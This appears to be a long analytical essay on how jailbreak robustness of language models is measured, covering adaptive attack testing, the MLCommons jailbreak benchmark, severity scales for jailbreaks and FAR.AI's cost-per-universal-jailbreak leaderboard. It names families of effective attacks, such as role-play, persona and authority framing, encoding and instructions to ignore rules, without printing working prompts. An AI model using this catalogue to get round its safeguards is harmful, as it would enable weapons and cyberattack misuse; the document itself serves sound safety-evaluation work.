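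Testers can partly deal with this by including the fixed attacks as starting points, so that the adaptive rate can't be lower than the static one. They can also report the rate at several budgets, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5. But more testing can't make the measured rate an upper bound. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model held out in only 36%, so the general search had missed attacks that it was free to use.

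Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same search, and their reinforcement-learning attacker started from a closed model that outsiders can't obtain. Saving the successful attacks doesn't solve this. When Jain and colleagues replayed sequences that had already worked, the sequences succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time against the other two models. A saved set is useful for checking what happened, but as a test for other models it is a static corpus biased against the model it came from. To reproduce an adaptive result, testers have to run the whole search again, preferably several times, and report how much the rates vary.

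The third objection is that tailoring the attacks gives every model a different set of attacks, which seems to break the rule that a fair comparison needs the same test. *CART (2026)* shows how much the attacks can differ between runs. In its 49 runs, one model wrote the attacks and another judged the answers, and the judge's feedback influenced what the attacker tried next. An early success could lead the attacker to try more attacks like it. A mistake by the judge can therefore change which attacks the model faces, as well as how the tester counts the results. Nasr and colleagues found attackers raising their scores without achieving the goal, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

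### What to hold constant

Giving every model the same prompts can also bias the comparison, because one developer may have trained on them, or people may have written them to break one particular model. Giving the same attacker equal time with each model would be a better test, even though the attacker would use different prompts on each.

A shared procedure tests every model with the same goals, the same attacker with the same information and number of attempts, and the same judge. Only the wording of the attacks differs. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, this holds the attacker's conditions 𝒞 constant, which is necessary for comparing two success rates. It also makes training on old attacks less of a problem, because a model that has learned to recognize particular texts scores well only if it also resists the new ones. For example, the targeted attacker in *False Floors* applied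 the same rule, "pick a template for each model", to all five models and exposed a weakness in GPT-5.4 Mini that a single shared template had mostly missed.

Testing every model with the same procedure can still favour one of them. Jain and colleagues had each of three models attack all three, itself included, with 105 runs for each pairing of attacker and target.

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
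|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Changing the attacker changed the attack success rates a lot, but the order of the targets stayed the same apart from ties. The gaps between targets were less stable. Gemini failed about 1.5 times as often as Opus when Opus was the attacker, and 3.4 times as often when Gemini was. Using several attackers and counting a goal as achieved if any of them succeeds makes the result less dependent on any one attacker. Pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many runs.

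Comparing defences is harder than comparing models, because defences work in different ways. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report an automated attack that works well against layered defences without changes for each one, and they present it as a step towards standardized testing. But Tramèr and colleagues needed different strategies for different defences, and a fixed program would favour whichever defence its designers had not thought about. It may be fairer to test each defence with a new attack, written by attackers with the same expertise, time and access to the system.

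## The MLCommons benchmark and the severity of harm

A plain attack success rate counts help with an insulting poem as much as help with a chemical weapon, even when every model faces the same attacker on the same goals. In a test with 90 minor goals and 10 severe ones, a model that helps with only the 10 severe goals gets the same 10% rate as a model that helps with only 10 of the minor ones.

| | Failure rate on minor goals | Failure rate on severe goals | ASR | ASR if each severe goal counts ten times |
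|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 20% | 0% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Model N | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 34% |

Model N has the lower ASR, although it helps with six of the ten severe goals and Model M helps with none. In the last column, the ten severe goals count as 100, which makes the total 190. Out of that total, M's failures add up to 18 and N's to 64.5.

The factor of ten is arbitrary, but it hardly matters here, because M rates as safer whenever a severe goal counts for more than 2.25 minor ones. If N failed on only 20% of the severe goals, the threshold would be 6.75, and reasonable people might disagree about which model is safer.

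Severity is separate from frequency. If s₁ is the harm that one success on the first kind of goal does, and the weights w and failure rates f are as before, then:

average harm per attack = w₁s₁f₁ + w₂s₂f₂ + … + wₘsₘfₘ

A team that wants to estimate harm has to justify both w and s. Severe goals may be rare among real attacks, and they can take longer to achieve. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

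### Eleven hazards with equal weight

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, tests models against jailbreaks for many kinds of harm. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2025, compared the safety of 39 text models with and without known jailbreaks. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the attacks lowered the average safety score by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the models got a lower grade.

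Version 0.7, from February 2026, was a classification of attacks rather than a new test. It sorted single-message jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 mechanisms so that testers could state which kinds of attack a corpus covers. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 and tested eight open-weight models.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a test with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. The testers gave each model every request both unaltered and disguised with jailbreaks. They used 12 jailbreaks but left one out of the results because the automated judge could not assess it properly. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share of safe responses under attack. A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe.

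| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

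The figures in the last row are plain averages of the 11 hazards, so copyright infringement counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. How MLCommons divided the hazards also affects the weights. Three categories concern sexual content or sexual crimes and make up 27% of the total, while indiscriminate weapons are one category and make up 9%.

If weapons counted ten times as much as any other hazard, the unsafe rate under attack would fall only slightly, from 18.7% to 18.3%. The baseline rate would fall from 11.1% to 7.7%, so the gap between them would grow from 7.6 to 10.6 points. But these are averages over eight models, and one of them could still resemble Model N. Outsiders can't check, because MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by hazard.

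The baseline rates also depend on how MLCommons chose the requests. It tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely. It then favoured the requests that most models had answered safely. The resulting rates therefore don't estimate how often models comply with such requests in general. Some are also based on very few failures. The 1.6% for violent crimes, for example, is three unsafe responses out of 192.

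### What subtracting a baseline does

Subtracting the baseline cancels out the requests that a model fulfils with or without an attack. Harmless requests, for example, raise both rates equally, although including them still makes the difference between the rates smaller.

But a model with poor baseline safety can have a small gap. Suppose Model R responds unsafely to 40% of plain requests and 45% of disguised ones, and Model S to 2% and 20%. R's gap is 5 points and S's is 18, yet an attacker gets an unsafe response from R more than twice as often as from S. A model that complies with every request has a gap of zero. MLCommons therefore treats baseline safety and resistance to attacks as separate properties, and bases its grades on the unsafe rates instead of the gap.

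The results by hazard show a similar pattern. Baseline rates ranged from 1.6% to 20.3%, but the rates under attack were all between 14.8% and 22.7%. The hazards with the largest gaps between the two rates were therefore mostly those that models handled best without an attack.

The gap still depends on the mix of attacks. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. With the same models and an 11.1% baseline, the gap would be about 25 points if the benchmark used only role-play and template attacks, and 1 to 4 points if it used only the weaker kinds.

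DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of three models with a negative Resilience Gap, which means that it responded unsafely less often under attack than without one. Yet Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI had found that a single public jailbreak made the same model comply with every request they tried. The two teams used different requests and judges, but the choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. The Resilience Gap averages over 11 attacks, while a real attacker needs only one that works.

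A model could get a negative gap by recognizing the form of a jailbreak and refusing it regardless of content, or by failing to understand an encoded request. The judge could also have scored some responses incorrectly. MLCommons could not tell which explanation was right. A measure that counts a request as broken if either the plain version or any attack works could never produce a negative gap.

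### Why the average gap fell from 20 to 8 points

The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.6 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against reading the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. In February, MLCommons (2026) had aimed to update its classification as new jailbreaks appear while keeping it stable enough for comparisons over time. Even with a stable classification, scores from different versions aren't comparable unless testers also run some of the old models on the new version.

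The mix of models alone had a large effect on the overall gap. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. MLCommons had planned to test five of each size, but two models became unavailable. Giving the two sizes equal weight would raise the overall gap from 7.6 to about 10 points.

The difference between small and large models may be partly due to how MLCommons tuned the attacks. It chose the settings that worked best on three models, two of them small. One of the small ones, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the three smaller models tested, and MLCommons acknowledges that this may have inflated that model's gap.

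The grades also depend on the set of models. MLCommons divides a model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of at most 0.5 earns "Very Good", a ratio below 1.5 "Good", a ratio below 3 "Fair" and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. If the reference model's rate is 8%, a model with a rate of 20% has a ratio of 2.5 and gets "Fair". The reference is the smaller model with the second-lowest unsafe rate without an attack. There are only three smaller models, so replacing one could change the grades of the whole group.

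Judge errors make the gap even less certain. On a set of human-labelled responses, the judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the benchmark, where it marked only 18.7% of all responses under attack as unsafe. Subtracting the baseline removes false alarms only if they are equally common with and without an attack. MLCommons found responses to jailbreaks harder to judge, so some of the measured gap could come from the judge's errors.

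### Rating the jailbreak instead of the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has proposed a severity scale for individual jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the scale considers what capabilities a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The proposal follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage that could do.

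Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for cyberattacks in July 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic explicitly modelled the draft on CVSS and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes, three of which resemble the Forum's:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
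- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the jailbreak works on. One that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

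The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find this flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak and output would now be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity ratings, like attack success rates, therefore need a date.

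Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain also requires specifying a model, because the same jailbreak might unlock expert help from a strong model but nothing useful from a weak one.

These ratings avoid much of the weighting problem because they don't need a corpus with a fixed mix of goals, but they are hard to use for ranking models. If testers find two critical jailbreaks for one model and none for another, the second model may be safer, or the testers may have spent less time on it. The breadth score also depends on which tasks the testers tried, since a jailbreak that works on every task in a short list could fail on most tasks in a longer one.

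### Who sets the weights?

Each severity level in Anthropic's draft is meant to be several times as serious as the level below, but the draft does not specify how much more a severe jailbreak should count than a minor one. One critical jailbreak would count as much as 27 at level 1 if each level were three times as serious as the one below, or 1,000 if each were ten times as serious.

Developers currently have a lot of influence over these judgments and an interest in the outcome. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that AI companies dispute how severe reported jailbreaks are and grade the reports by their own opaque rubrics. One of its authors leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so the article gives one side's view. The stakes are high for both sides. The article also describes how the US government shut down access to Claude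 Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for narrow cyberattack tasks. With a shared scale, the company and the government would at least have to say whether they disagreed about the capability gain, the breadth or something else.

Reporting each hazard separately, like reporting each kind of attack separately, can show which of two models is safer without weights only if one model does at least as well as the other on every hazard. If one is better on weapons and the other on fraud, a buyer still has to decide which hazard matters more. Separate results let buyers apply their own priorities, and a hospital's might differ from a bank's.

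Dividing the results by hazard doesn't remove the weights within each hazard. Requests about a crude explosive and a pandemic pathogen could both count as indiscriminate weapons, and the rate for that category would depend on how many of each it contained. Dividing the results also leaves fewer requests in each group. If a model responds safely to all 24 plain requests about weapons, its true unsafe rate on such requests could still be as high as 12%.

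MLCommons withholds its results for each model and hazard partly for this reason, and will publish them only once it can give margins of error. It was also concerned that a detailed table could show attackers which model to choose. For indiscriminate weapons, it doesn't expect to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish each model's results eventually, because child-safety experts said they would be useful to organizations that respond to such abuse.

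### Does a successful jailbreak deliver harm?

An attack with a severe goal does little harm if the model's answer is useless. The MLCommons judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either is classed as unsafe. A response that endorses a violent crime therefore counts the same as one that explains how to commit it, and neither score measures whether the instructions would work.

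Nine people who labelled the same 40 responses agreed well on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88. They agreed less on the two separate scores, acceptance (0.54) and practical help (0.63). Testers who want to count only the responses that help an attacker would therefore have to use a less reliable judgment than the one MLCommons uses.

Another way to measure usefulness is to put exam questions with known answers into a jailbreak and see whether the model's accuracy falls. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "jailbreak tax". If complicated jailbreaks reduce accuracy so much that the model's answers become unreliable, an attack success rate overstates the danger.

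More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken, according to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when it could reason at length.

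One reason is that 19 of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher reduced the accuracy of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. GCG's added strings of text barely reduced even Haiku's accuracy.

The 2025 and 2026 findings are compatible because the size of the loss depends on both the jailbreak and the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier work had not tested the most capable models and had mostly used attacks from academic papers. Most of their own jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

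Multiple-choice questions may make the loss look too small, since a model that guesses still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and by 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

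Small losses in accuracy could add up over a long task. If a plan had ten independent steps that all had to be right, and a jailbreak cut the model's accuracy by 7.7% on each, the chance of getting the whole plan right would fall by 55%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors compound in this way but did not test this. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

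The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters more to an attacker than how much the jailbreak has worsened them. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning was more accurate on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose very different risks. In the MLCommons test, attacks weakened the smaller models' safeguards much more than the larger models', but each successful attack on a larger model may have given the attacker better help.

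## The FAR.AI leaderboard: the dollar cost of a jailbreak

A jailbreak that gets expert help out of a model is less dangerous if few attackers can afford to find it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model they tested. They define a universal jailbreak as a fixed attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. In their tests for FAR.AI in June and July 2026, the estimated cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200 for each model.

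A price is easier to interpret than an attack success rate, and it doesn't average over a mix of strong and weak attacks. But it is the price of searching one collection of attacks, and searching another could give a different price.

### 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them instead of copying them, because developers often block the exact text of well-known jailbreaks. The techniques have different roles:

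- 23 carry the harmful request, for example by placing it inside a story or a technical document.
- 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a claim of authority.
- 17 change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
- Six are fixed follow-up messages, which the tester sends after the model's first answer.

These techniques can combine in more than 100 million valid ways, and the team tested 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the 23 ways of carrying a request. One experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, keeping the same even spread but picking additions that tend to work in practice. The red-teamer didn't tailor these attacks to any particular model or domain.

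In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that almost none of the techniques work alone. He was surprised that many of the most effective ones resemble social engineering more than technical tricks.

All 1,500 attacks are static. The team left out adaptive attacks because a separate search against each model would have cost too much at this scale.

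### Goals that specialists reviewed

The test set has 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals include an explicit harmful intent. The other half are requests for technical information with no reason given, and the team looked for information with little or no legitimate use.

A language model wrote the technical goals, three others rated them, and the team picked 180. Two outside specialists then rated each goal on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could rephrase it as an innocent question. The team revised the goals that fell short. This check was much more careful than the one in the 160-prompt study. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has industrial or educational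 uses.

The team also sent every goal to each model ten times with no attack, and counted a goal as a success if any of the ten answers was harmful. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Harmless requests can therefore have added only a few percentage points to the success rates in this test.

No model answered any of the openly malicious goals without an attack. But once the models were attacked, these goals were barely harder to achieve than the technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

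### Three rounds of screening

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals against four models would take more than two million attempts. The team used three rounds instead, and treated each combination of attack, model and domain separately.

| Round | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first round cheaply discards most weak attacks and keeps most strong ones. An attack that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

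GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much it covered of a checklist of harmful content for that goal. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success. The checklist matters because some newer models are trained to answer in a helpful tone while leaving out anything dangerous, and a simple judge might count those answers as successes.

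The judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers. It counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because after the first round of labelling the team re-examined only the 84 answers on which the judge and the labeller disagreed. This check lowered the error rates from 2.9% and 28.5%, but it couldn't find answers that both had got wrong.

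Because the judge missed some successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. At these error rates, an attack that actually worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% on average and usually fall short of the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes, even an attack that always worked would average 67%. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, though this calculation is rough because the judge may miss fewer successes from the strongest attacks.

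Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it doesn't affect the comparison between models. The judge missed similar shares of the real successes for Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5 (23.0%), and Gemini (24.7%), which supports their argument for those two companies' models. The miss rate is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because the re-examination found no real successes among the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

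### 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

An attack counts once in this table if it is universal in at least one domain. Most of the random attacks worked in only one domain, while many of the expert-chosen attacks worked in three or more.

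Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as developers release them, but the July results don't cover any that came out later.

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. One reason may be a filter in front of the model. With no attack, Google's and Grok's services rejected between 81% and 100% of biology requests before the model generated anything, but they rejected none of the requests about cyberattacks or explosives. Gleave attributes this difference to developers working on biology first, partly because dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in that field. The judge's high miss rate in biology may also have hidden some successes, although the same judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

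### From a count to a price

Each headline price is the amount the team spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That is about $3,700 divided by 63 for Grok and about $5,000 divided by 18 for Gemini. Gemini's price is 4.8 times as high as Grok's because testing Gemini cost 1.4 times as much and produced 3.5 times fewer universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The technical results don't support this, since no attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

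Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also calculated what it would cost to find one in a given domain and stop. They imagine an attacker who goes through the candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. If it survives, the attacker continues to 103 requests and accepts it if at least 78 succeed. The formula is:

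price = c × [8 + 95s] × (N ÷ W) × R

The parts of the formula are:

- c is the average cost of one attempt, based on the amount of text and the price the model's developer charges.
- s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen. Every candidate costs eight requests, and those that pass cost 95 more.
- N is the number of candidates. W is the sum of their weights, where a candidate's weight is its chance of passing the screen times its chance of passing the full check. N ÷ W is therefore the average number of candidates the attacker goes through.
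- R is a correction for near-duplicates.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of requests for which an attack with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of passing a significance test, and an attack with a true success rate of 85% has at least an 80% chance of passing.

The team adjusts each candidate's measured success rate before calculating its chance of passing the full check. A rate of 50% or less counts as zero and a rate of 90% or more counts as certain success, with a sliding scale in between. An attack that works on 90% of requests therefore has a weight of almost 1, while one that works on 75% has a weight of about 0.36.

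Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, and the weights add up to 20. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about $44. If R is 3, the reported price is about $131.

### Should similar jailbreaks cost more?

R is meant to distinguish a model with ten separate weaknesses from a model with one weakness that ten similar attacks exploit. For each pair of attacks, the team divides the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either one, ignoring any technique that all the candidates use. If n working attacks have equal weights and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the correction is:

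R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Ten attacks with nothing in common give an R of 1, ten with an overlap of 20% give 2.8, and ten made from the same techniques give 10.

The number of separate weaknesses is useful to know, because a developer can fix one weakness more easily than ten. But it doesn't affect the attacker's cost in the formula. If one candidate in 20 works and the attacker draws candidates at random, the attacker needs 20 tries on average, however similar the working candidates are.

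The correction also makes this part of the price less sensitive to how many attacks work. With 1,000 candidates and an overlap of 20%, N ÷ W times R is 280 when ten attacks work and 208 when 100 do, so ten times as many working attacks would lower it by only about a quarter.

The table shows the resulting prices, along with those for an attacker who skips the screen and tries every candidate on all 103 requests.

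| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in all four domains where both have a price, so their order would be the same however those domains were weighted. The order of the domains is much less stable. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but it is the most expensive of the four by the longer formula. The correction for near-duplicates could explain this change if many of the successful cyberattack jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas.

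### Changing the settings

Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings one at a time and took each model's median price across the five domains. The order of the models never changed, but Grok's price ranged from $122 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to about $3,300 as the number of screening requests went from 0 to 30. Both prices were lowest with three requests, because a longer screen wastes money on attacks that don't work.

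Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowered the price, even though fewer attacks meet a higher threshold, because the full check takes fewer requests. By the sample-size formula, it takes 142 requests at a threshold of 60% and 25 at 90%. Much of the price is therefore the cost of verifying that a jailbreak is reliable, and an attacker who didn't need that assurance would pay less.

None of these variations changed the 67 techniques or the way the team combined them, so they don't test how much the ranking depends on the attacks.

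### What zero successes can prove

The formula gives no finite price for a model with no observed universal jailbreaks, because it would divide by zero. The team uses a statistical bound instead. If a share r of all possible attacks is universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − r)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so after 1,000 draws with no universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that r is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of draws.

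Even 0.3% of 100 million combinations would be 300,000 jailbreaks. The rule also applies only to attacks drawn at random in the same way. The 500 expert-chosen attacks are not a random sample, so their failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence of robustness but doesn't give a 95% limit on what other experts might find.

The team applies the rule by setting W, the sum of the weights, to 3 when no attack was universal. This gives a lower bound on the average cost, but a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find a working attack within 100 tries.

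The $14,200 figure is hard to interpret as a property of any one model. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the models have different costs per attempt. It is also the same with and without the screen, although the formula implies that screening should make failed candidates much cheaper, since the attacker sends eight requests instead of 103. If almost no candidate passed the screen, the bound would fall from $14,200 to about $1,100.

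A rougher calculation also gives a lower figure. The team spent about $5,000 on random search against Gemini. If the same spending on another model had produced no universal jailbreaks, the expected number could still be up to three under the rule of three, so the average cost per jailbreak would be at least about $1,700.

With these lower bounds, the test provides weaker evidence for a large price gap. They don't mean that the two models are easier to break than FAR.AI suggests, since their true prices could be far above $14,200. The launch post says that prices varied by more than a hundredfold, but with a bound of $1,100, the test would show only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least five to 11 times as much to break as Grok in the four domains, and at least two to four times as much as Gemini.

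Universal jailbreaks for the stronger models do exist. AI Frontiers mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so finding none among 1,500 static attacks didn't mean the model was secure.

### Random attacks against expert choices

The expert-chosen attacks are a partial test of whether the ranking depends on the corpus. Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks under both methods, Gemini was next, and the other two had none. But Grok had 3.5 times as many as Gemini with random attacks and only 1.7 times as many with expert-chosen ones.

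Success rates by domain also followed a similar pattern under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of two models and five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found, but did not uncover new kinds.

This is good evidence that the order of these two models doesn't depend on how someone combines the 67 techniques. It is weaker evidence about other techniques, because both methods used the same collection. Ten points is a small sample for a correlation, and some of the agreement probably comes from biology, where both models did well under both methods. A harder test would be to split the 23 ways of carrying a request into two groups, calculate prices separately for each, and see whether the ranking holds. The existing data should be enough to do this.

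Some techniques raised the success rate in every domain for both Grok and Gemini, while others raised it for some combinations of model and domain and left it unchanged or lowered it for the rest. A collection with more techniques of the second kind could narrow or reverse the gap between the two models.

A ranking by F5, which sells security products, has the same models at the top and bottom. In *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top in August 2026, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. F5 used its own tests, so this is some evidence that the broad result doesn't depend on FAR.AI's choice of attacks.

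Versions of the same model are harder to rank. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Which version is safer depends on how much weight one gives to biology.

### What the price leaves out

The 75% threshold can hide weaknesses. Suppose 100 attacks each work on 70% of the goals against one model, while a single attack works on 80% of the goals against another. Only the second model has a universal jailbreak, so it would look less secure. But someone who wanted the answer to one dangerous question would probably get it more easily from the first model.

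The measured cost of a jailbreak also depends on what developers charge for their models. If a company doubled the price of its model without changing the safeguards, the measured cost would double too. Counting attempts instead of dollars would avoid this, although dollars are more relevant to an attacker with a fixed budget.

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so their prices exclude the work of collecting the techniques and writing the software. They therefore present the prices as a comparison of how hard the models are to break, not as what a particular attacker would pay. The prices also exclude expertise. Since 77% of the expert's attacks were universal for Grok, someone with that list would need to try only one or two, and most of the real cost would be the expert's time.

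The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But they cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks barely reduce the accuracy of the most capable models, and argue that the differences between models in this test are too large for lost accuracy to explain. That argument is reasonable for the comparison with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks, but less certain for the smaller gap between Grok and Gemini.

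### A minimum standard instead of a ranking

FAR.AI also uses the test to apply a pass-or-fail rule called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if any known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques reliably gets it to give practical help with the weapons or cyberattacks in the test. FAR.AI considers this a fair minimum because the techniques are widely accessible and some developers already defend against them. It recommends several layers of protection, including filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning, so that one layer can stop attacks that another misses.

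One reliable jailbreak is enough for a model to fail, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail however someone weights the 1,500 attacks.

A pass depends much more on the collection of techniques, since a developer could train a model to resist only these 67. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't make a model secure, and it plans to update the collection as attackers develop new techniques.

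## Attacker effort in compute and expert hours

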